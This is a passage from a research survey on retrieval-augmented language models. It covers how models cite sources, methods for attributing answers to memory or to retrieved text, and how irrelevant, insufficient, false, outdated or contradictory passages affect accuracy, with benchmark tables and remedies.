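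van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the mechanism in Llama-3.1-8B. They asked questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" with either a relevant document or an irrelevant one, then swapped internal vectors between the two runs. Changing the vector for "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or remove the citation, even though the question was identical in both runs. The vector apparently recorded that the same name had appeared in the document. The vector for the answer itself was not among the most important.

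When the researchers strengthened the citation-promoting parts of the network by 20%, they restored more than 90% of missing citations, with almost no change in whether the answers were correct. This suggests that answering and citing are at least partly separate processes. The study covered one model and mostly single-document prompts, and it did not trace how the model produced its answers, so it cannot show how much the processes overlap.

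The replacement test by Abbas and colleagues gives more direct evidence about the citations that models attach to answers produced from memory. The table leaves out the two smallest models, which often failed to cite at all.

| Model | Answers from memory | Cited, when the answer came from memory | Cited, when the answer came from the passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
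| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

The presence of a citation is almost useless for determining whether a model answered from memory. Abbas and colleagues tried an entailment model, which predicts whether one text supports another, but it could not distinguish between answers from memory and answers based on the retrieved passages (average AUC 0.51). Their explanation is that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer.

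That explanation does not fit this test, though it is reasonable for ordinary use. The researchers had changed the number in every passage, so no passage could support an answer from memory. A good checker should have detected the mismatch, so the result mainly shows that the checker was poor at comparing numbers. When a passage and the model's memory agree, even a perfect checker would confirm the citation without showing which one the answer came from.

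### Ten methods on the same answers

Abbas and colleagues used their replacement results to score ten attribution methods. Here, AUC is the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen memory-based answer as more likely to have come from memory than a randomly chosen passage-based answer.

| What the method measures | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Change in the model's predictions for the disputed number when all passages are removed | 0.79 |
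| The same kind of change over the whole sentence | 0.67 to 0.70 |
| Effect of removing or isolating single passages | 0.59 to 0.67 |
| Whether a passage supports the answer | 0.51 |

ContextCite is designed to predict the effect of deleting text. On Qwen2.5-7B, its AUC was 0.51 for predicting whether the model would stick to its original answer when the text changed. The effect of deleting text is therefore a poor guide to this behaviour, but the result does not mean that ContextCite fails at its own task.

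Even the best method mostly detected what the model already knew. Knowing an answer makes a model more likely to rely on memory, but the model usually still follows the passage. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original number without any passages for 220 of the claims. It answered 13.2% of these from memory and followed the edited passage for the other 191. When it could not produce the number unaided, 2.9% of its answers came from memory.

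These methods are not yet accurate enough for a warning label. At best, 45% of the answers they flagged came from memory, so most of the warnings would have been false. Abbas and colleagues tested only models with up to 14 billion parameters, and almost all the answers contained numbers, so these rates may not apply to the largest assistants or to other kinds of statement.

In both the replacement and internal tests, retrieved text usually had a strong influence on the answer. In the main test by Abbas and colleagues, between 84% and 99% of the classified answers followed the edited passages, and Farahani and Johansson found that Atlas also mostly copied from its passages. Two studies of different models suggest that a name shared by the question and the passage can trigger copying or citing. These results make the retrieved text useful evidence about a model's behaviour in general, but much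 weaker evidence about any one answer.

When the passage and the model's memory agree, none of the tests establishes which one the answer originally came from. Suppose a model gives "Stockholm" a probability of 0.9 both with and without a passage that names it, but answers "Milan" when the passage is changed to name Milan. Removal shows that the model did not need the passage, and replacement shows that the passage could override its memory. Neither shows whether the original "Stockholm" came from the passage, from memory or from both.

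## When the retrieved evidence is poor

Retrieved text can be off topic, incomplete, out of date or wrong, and two pages can contradict each other. These faults lower accuracy in different ways, and each changes what a reader can learn from the sources shown with an answer.

*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) discusses how many food allergens require labels in the United States. The answer is nine, because sesame joined the list in 2023. The pages in this table are invented.

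| Fault | Retrieved page | What a reader who checks the page finds |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | A guide to treating hay fever | Nothing about the question |
| Insufficient | An article on allergy labels that gives no number | The right topic but no answer |
| Outdated | A 2022 list of eight allergens | Clear support for a wrong answer, and perhaps a date |
| False | A page that gives the number as twelve | Clear support for a wrong answer |
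| Contradictory | One page that lists eight and another that lists nine | Support for either answer |

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines retrieved text as sufficient if it contains enough information to construct a plausible answer. The answer does not have to be true, so false and outdated pages can be sufficient, but contradictory text usually is not. Irrelevant text is an extreme case of insufficient text, worth treating separately because a reader can spot it more easily.

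### How much damage each design allows

kNN-LM has a fixed limit. If every neighbour holds the same wrong token, that token's probability rises from m to λ + (1 − λ)m, an increase of at most λ. As when neighbours correct a wrong answer, they can change the base model's choice only if its lead is less than λ / (1 − λ), or one third at λ = 0.25. A base model that gives the right token 0.60 and the wrong one 0.20 therefore keeps its choice, with final probabilities of 0.45 and 0.40. Above λ = 0.5, neighbours that all agree on a wrong token always win, and Khandelwal and colleagues used 0.65 to adapt a Wikipedia model to books.

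Geng and colleagues measured what happens when the datastore does not suit the text. One datastore held Wikipedia, news and reviews, and the other held mathematics textbooks.

| Model and datastore | Perplexity on Wikipedia | Perplexity on mathematics textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B alone | 10.63 | 7.90 |
| With the Wikipedia datastore | 9.74 | 8.75 |
| With the mathematics datastore | 11.33 | 7.23 |
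| Llama-3 8B alone | 9.70 | 5.36 |
| With the Wikipedia datastore | 9.32 | 6.03 |
| With the mathematics datastore | 10.37 | 5.22 |
| Mistral-7B alone | 9.72 | 5.64 |
| With the Wikipedia datastore | 9.29 | 6.41 |
| With the mathematics datastore | 10.49 | 5.59 |

The wrong datastore raised perplexity by 7% to 14%, while the right one lowered it by 1% to 8%. If someone doesn't know in advance what text the model will be used on, adding a datastore could easily do more harm than good. Still, for Llama-2 on Wikipedia text with λ = 0.2, the mathematics textbooks raised perplexity by 7%, well below the increase of at least 25% that a datastore would have caused if it had missed every token.

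REALM's safeguard is the null document, the empty passage among its candidates. Since every term in REALM's sum is at least zero,

p(y | x) ≥ p(∅ | x) · p(y | ∅, x)

The null document's weight, p(∅ | x), works like 1 − λ in kNN-LM, but the retriever sets it separately for each input. If the encoder gives the correct word a probability of 0.5 without a passage, a null weight of 0.9 guarantees a final probability of at least 0.45, while a weight of 0.1 guarantees only 0.05. The protection therefore depends on the retriever giving the null document a high weight when the other candidates are poor. It also applies only when REALM fills in blanks, because for question answering Guu and colleagues require the answer to be a span of a retrieved document, and an empty document has no spans.

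A concatenation model has no built-in limit on how much a retrieved passage can affect its prediction. One sentence can change its whole output distribution. For example, Atlas named Milan as the capital of Sweden with a probability of 0.98 after reading that Milan was well known there. Any resistance to bad passages has to come from training or instructions.

### Irrelevant passages

Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known early test in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*. They gave the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 a few worked examples and then questions from five benchmarks. The model received no passage, Google's top result, a low-ranked result (usually about tenth), or the top result for a different question. For multi-step questions, the system searched at each step.

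| Benchmark | No passage | Top result | Low-ranked result | Result for another question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 29.6 | 40.6 | 31.0 | 22.0 |
| 2WikiMQA (several facts) | 32.0 | 53.1 | 29.6 | 17.5 |
| Bamboogle (several facts) | 47.4 | 62.7 | 38.1 | 26.3 |
| StrategyQA (yes or no) | 65.6 | 59.6 | 62.1 | 52.7 |
| Fermi (rough estimates) | 27.7 | 25.6 | 23.6 | 13.8 |

Even Google's top result lowered scores on StrategyQA and Fermi. StrategyQA asks, for example, whether Arnold Schwarzenegger could deadlift a black rhinoceros, and few web pages discuss that directly. When the model was given search results for a different question, it did little better than guessing on StrategyQA. Real searches rarely fail that badly, so the low-ranked results are a better guide to the effect of ordinary search errors. They lowered scores much less, and didn't lower them at all on Natural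 Questions.

The worked examples caused part of the harm. In the table, the examples for the three retrieval columns came with a mix of top and low-ranked passages. When the examples had no passages, retrieving an unrelated passage lowered the Natural Questions score only from 29.6 to 28.2, but the score fell to 17.2 when the examples always had the top-ranked passage. The model apparently learned from seeing only good passages to rely on whatever it received.

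Yoran and colleagues also read a sample of questions that the model answered correctly without retrieval but incorrectly with it. On Natural Questions, the wrong answer appeared in the passage in 77% of the errors with low-ranked results, but in only 37% of the errors with results retrieved for another question. In the other 63%, adding the passage changed the answer even though the new answer did not appear in it. A reader comparing the answer with the passage would probably conclude, wrongly, that the passage had no effect.

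The problem has not disappeared, although newer models handle long inputs better than Llama-2. *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (Wang, Ma and Kumar, 2025) reports that longer contexts bring in more irrelevant text, which lowers performance.

### Insufficient passages

Relevance is a poor test of whether a passage can answer a question. Rashtchian and Juan use a question about the laboratory whose room 404 supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its name. A page that explains what the error means is highly relevant but does not name a laboratory. A page that names CERN is sufficient. (The room 404 story is a popular myth, so that page is also false.)

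A small detail can determine whether a retrieved text is sufficient to answer a question. "Ali lives in Paris" does not establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, it is sufficient to conclude that Ali lives in France.

Joren and colleagues labelled 115 difficult pairs of questions and retrieved texts by hand, judging the texts sufficient to answer 63 of the questions and insufficient for 52. They then classified each model's responses as correct, wrong or abstaining (declining to answer).

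| Model | Sufficient: correct | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: correct | Insufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 25.4% | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

The insufficient group has only 52 questions, so each answer moves a score by about two points and the ranking of the models means little. It is clearer that every model abstained on at least half of these questions but also gave wrong answers when it should have abstained.

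Retrieval can make models less willing to abstain. On FreshQA, a set of questions about current facts, Gemini 1.5 Pro declined to answer 100% of questions without retrieved text and 18.6% with it. Much of that fall is desirable, because the retrieved text was sufficient for 77.4% of the questions. More worryingly, Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions without retrieved text and 66.1% when the retrieved text was insufficient. The first figure covers all the questions and the second covers only those for which retrieval failed, so some of the difference may arise because those questions were harder.

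Retrieved text can also help when it is insufficient to answer the question. Joren and colleagues report that, with such text, leading models correctly answered 35% to 62% of questions on larger benchmarks. Some questions had only two possible answers, and for others the model supplied a missing fact. One question asks which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played in *Married... with Children*. The retrieved text listed the film's actresses but not their television roles, so a model had to know the role already. A reader would see a relevant source beside a correct answer, although the source supports only half of it.

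### False passages

Earlier studies differed on how often models follow false passages. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, models kept their original answer about 47% of the time when a passage contained a substituted name. In a later study that used fluent false passages, models followed them about 96% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) attributes the gap to text quality, since swapping one name can leave a passage that no longer makes sense. This explanation is reasonable, but the paper did not test it directly.

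Jeripity Venkata used 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works, and put one false sentence in front of each, such as a claim that the wrong person had directed a film. In another version, the model first answered without the false sentence, then saw it presented as a new source that disagreed. For 100 of the questions, Jeripity Venkata also tested telling the model to use its own knowledge and warning it that the document might contain errors.

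| Model | False sentence followed | Followed after the model had answered | Followed when told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |

The figures near 100% include questions the models got wrong even without the false sentence. Without it, GPT-5.5 answered 62% of the questions correctly and Claude 52%. But knowing the answer helped little. In a version that reminded GPT-5.5 of its earlier answer, it followed the false sentence about 98% of the time, whether that answer had been right or wrong.

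Well-known facts were harder to override once a model had answered. GPT-5.5 then followed the false sentence for 94.6% of the most obscure subjects and 71.0% of the best known. (The paper's discussion mistakenly gives the 94.6% as the figure for well-known facts.)

This experiment is a better test of deference to a plain statement than of a search assistant, because the model saw no web address, surrounding text or other page that might have given the right answer. It is still strong evidence that capable models do not automatically check a supplied statement against what they know. An attacker can exploit this by planting false text where a system will retrieve it.

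The explanation may be entirely faithful even when the retrieved evidence is poor. If a retrieved sentence leads the model to name the wrong director and the model cites it, the citation correctly identifies the cause of the error but doesn't show that the answer is wrong.

### Outdated passages

An outdated page is harder to detect than an invented claim, because it was once correct and may come from a reliable publisher. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) reports that old passages can anchor models to obsolete answers. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) concerns the worst case, where outdated text overrides an answer the model would have got right. Searching the live web does not fully solve the problem, and *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) examines such failures.

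A model can also make the opposite error and reject a new page in favour of old knowledge. According to *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), models are harder to persuade about facts that change or are in dispute, and these traits predicted resistance better than a fact's popularity did. Jeripity Venkata reports a modest correlation, 0.27 in magnitude, but it is awkward for retrieval because a model most needs a newer source for facts that change.

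Benchmarks can hide both errors. If the answer key is as old as the retrieved page, outdated answers are marked correct and newer ones wrong. Showing a date beside each source would help a reader more than showing the passage alone, since nothing else in the invented 2022 allergen list indicates that it is obsolete.

### Contradictory passages

*Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) tested GPT-5.2 and five smaller models on conflicts between a model's own answer and a passage it is given. The researchers first looked for questions that a model answered the same way however they phrased the prompt. They then prepared a passage that agreed with the model, a plausible passage that contradicted it and an implausible one that did too. For example, the model might say that a boulder from an asteroid impact made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. The plausible alternative was the gravity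 of Mars, and the implausible one was a witch's dance party.

In one test, the models saw an agreeing passage and a contradicting one together, and the right response was to report both answers. With plausible contradictions, GPT-5.2 scored 59.7 out of 100 and the other models scored between 41.2 and 60.9. GPT-5.2 scored 66.6 with implausible contradictions, but that scoring is open to question because an assistant would lose points for dismissing an implausible claim such as the dance party. The results for plausible contradictions are more informative, and they show that models often failed to report both answers.

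When Sun and colleagues repeated the contradicting text, models made fewer errors, but their remaining errors were biased towards whichever answer appeared more often. Many copies of one mistaken page on the web could bias models in a similar way.

GPT-5.2 made errors when a passage conflicted with its memory, whether it was told to rely on the passage or on its own knowledge. When told to rely on its own knowledge, it scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with that knowledge, 33.7% when the passage plausibly contradicted it and 71.8% when the contradiction was implausible. When told to rely only on the passage, it scored about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with agreeing ones. The questions had more than one acceptable answer, so these scores measure whether the model used the source it was told to use, not whether its answer was true.

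The 33.7% seems to clash with Jeripity Venkata's finding that GPT-5.5 followed a false sentence only 6.1% of the time under a similar instruction. However, the two studies used different models and different evidence. Sun and colleagues used whole passages with realistic support for another answer, while Jeripity Venkata used a single unsupported sentence and an explicit warning about errors. An instruction that helps a model reject an unsupported claim may not work when the retrieved text argues for that claim well.

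An explanation can mislead by leaving out conflicting evidence. If a model reads two pages that disagree and cites only the one it followed, the citation can correctly identify the page behind the answer but omit the most useful fact for a reader, that the sources disagree.

### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to search only when necessary. Yoran and colleagues mention methods that retrieve when the model is unsure or when a question concerns something rare. On StrategyQA, skipping retrieval would have kept the score at 65.6 instead of 59.6. But a model can be confident about something that has changed. A rule based on rarity would also skip the search for a famous subject such as the prime minister of the United Kingdom, even though the model's answer might be out of date.

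For kNN-LM, the equivalent is to lower λ when the datastore is unsuitable. At λ = 0, Llama-2's perplexity on Wikipedia text would return from 11.33 to 10.63. But a single low λ also reduces the help from good neighbours, and choosing it requires suitable examples. Changing λ for every token could preserve more of the benefit, but it requires a reliable way to tell when the neighbours are wrong.

Yoran and colleagues tested a filter and a training method. The filter, a model with 407 million parameters, checked whether the passages supported the proposed answer. If they did not, the system used the answer it had produced without retrieval. For the training method, they fine-tuned Llama-2 on up to about 1,600 examples, in which each passage was equally likely to be a top result, a low-ranked result or a result for another question.

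| Benchmark and passage | No remedy | With filter | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, top result | 40.6 | 37.0 | 45.7 |
| Natural Questions, result for another question | 22.0 | 29.4 | 33.8 |
| 2WikiMQA, top result | 53.1 | 39.0 | 66.9 |
| 2WikiMQA, result for another question | 17.5 | 32.0 | 41.6 |
| StrategyQA, top result | 59.6 | 66.2 | 70.1 |
| StrategyQA, result for another question | 52.7 | 65.6 | 69.9 |

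The filter removed nearly all the harm from unrelated passages, but it also removed two thirds of the benefit of retrieval on 2WikiMQA. Yoran and colleagues examined cases where it had rejected useful passages. About half were mistakes by the filter. In at least a third of the rest, the model's output was correct but did not follow from the passage alone, partly because models can combine a passage with their own knowledge. A filter that requires the passage to fully support the answer rejects these cases even when it works as intended.

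Training the model on a mixture of good and bad passages worked better. Some of the improvement came from practice on the questions, since fine-tuning without any passages raised the Natural Questions score from 29.6 to 34.1. The mixture also mattered. When given passages retrieved for a different question, a model trained only on top results scored 37.5 on 2WikiMQA, compared with 41.6 for one trained on the mixture. This training requires access to the model's weights and a supply of suitable questions, and the benefit may not carry over to new tasks. On Fermi, which was not in the training data, a trained model scored 29.2 with the top result, while a similar model that never used retrieval scored 29.3.

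Neither remedy deals with false or outdated pages. A page that clearly states there are eight allergens supports the answer "eight", so the filter would accept it even if that number is out of date. The training passages were irrelevant or weak rather than deliberately wrong, so training probably did not teach the model to question clear statements.

Abstaining is safer when a wrong answer would do harm. Joren and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro was 93% accurate at judging whether text was sufficient to answer a question, on their 115 labelled examples. Refusing every question with insufficient text would lose many correct answers, so they combined a sufficiency label, from a smaller model, with the answering model's own confidence. A simple statistical model predicted errors from both, and the system declined to answer when the predicted risk exceeded a chosen level. This raised accuracy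 on the questions it answered by up to about 10 percentage points compared with using confidence alone. The sufficiency label gave no improvement for Gemma on MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions. The method also leaves more questions unanswered in return for fewer errors.

Training a model to abstain was less successful. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 2,000 MuSiQue questions, after replacing the answer with "I don't know" in 400 cases where the text was insufficient. Before training, the model abstained on 11.8% of test questions and gave wrong answers to 59.4%. Afterwards it abstained on 2.2% and gave wrong answers to 74.8%. The other 1,600 examples may have trained it to answer nearly every question.

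A developer can also tell a model to trust its own knowledge. This instruction protected the best models in Jeripity Venkata's experiment from false sentences, but it would also make a model more likely to ignore a correct new page. It is useful only when the developer has reason to trust the model more than the source.

If the retrieved text is merely incomplete, another search may find what is missing. Google Research's *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* gives the example of a project document that identifies a server but not its specifications, which the system can then look up in another database. But each extra search takes time, and the system may stop at the first clear answer even if it is false.

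### What sources can tell a reader about an error

A faithful account of a wrong answer can help people diagnose and correct the error. In one of Geng and colleagues' examples, the base model correctly named Tesco as the largest supermarket chain in the UK, but kNN-LM answered Asda. One retrieved context ended with "Supermarket giant", and the next word was "Asda". A reader can see the fault immediately, because a supermarket giant need not be the largest chain. A developer could respond by lowering λ or improving the search.

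A passage shown beside an answer that came from memory can mislead the reader. REALM, for instance, still gave the outdated answer "Thatcher" after it was switched to a newer copy of Wikipedia. Anyone who saw the newer pages beside that answer might assume that the answer was equally recent. If they noticed the error, they might blame the pages and try to correct them, even though switching to better pages had not changed the answer. The models that Abbas and colleagues tested usually attached citations even to answers from memory, so readers cannot tell from a citation alone whether an error came from the retrieved text or from memory.

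Guu and colleagues point out that their measure of retrieval utility can be negative because the passage is irrelevant, because predicting the word required no outside knowledge, or because the model had already stored the fact. A negative value alone therefore does not show that the passage is irrelevant.

Using another model to check whether an answer follows its source introduces a similar confusion. Sun and colleagues describe a passage on toothache that recommended sandpaper and motor oil. An answer repeated this advice faithfully, but GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous, although its task was only to judge whether the answer matched the passage. Over 50 examples, agreement between GPT-4o and a human judge was 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.90 between human judges.

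People may not catch these errors even if they can see the sources. Guu and colleagues did not test their claim about provenance and trust on users. Similar examples won some participants' trust in the *EUCA* study and made people's own judgements less accurate in the experiment by Glasgow and colleagues.

Those studies did not involve passages cited by a language model. With such passages, a reader can at least check whether the text supports the claim. This should expose irrelevant and insufficient passages, but many false and outdated ones would pass. A good user study would therefore measure how often people reject wrong answers with and without sources, and would report the results separately for each kind of faulty passage. Asking people how much they trust the system would not be enough, because trust can rise even when they catch no more errors.
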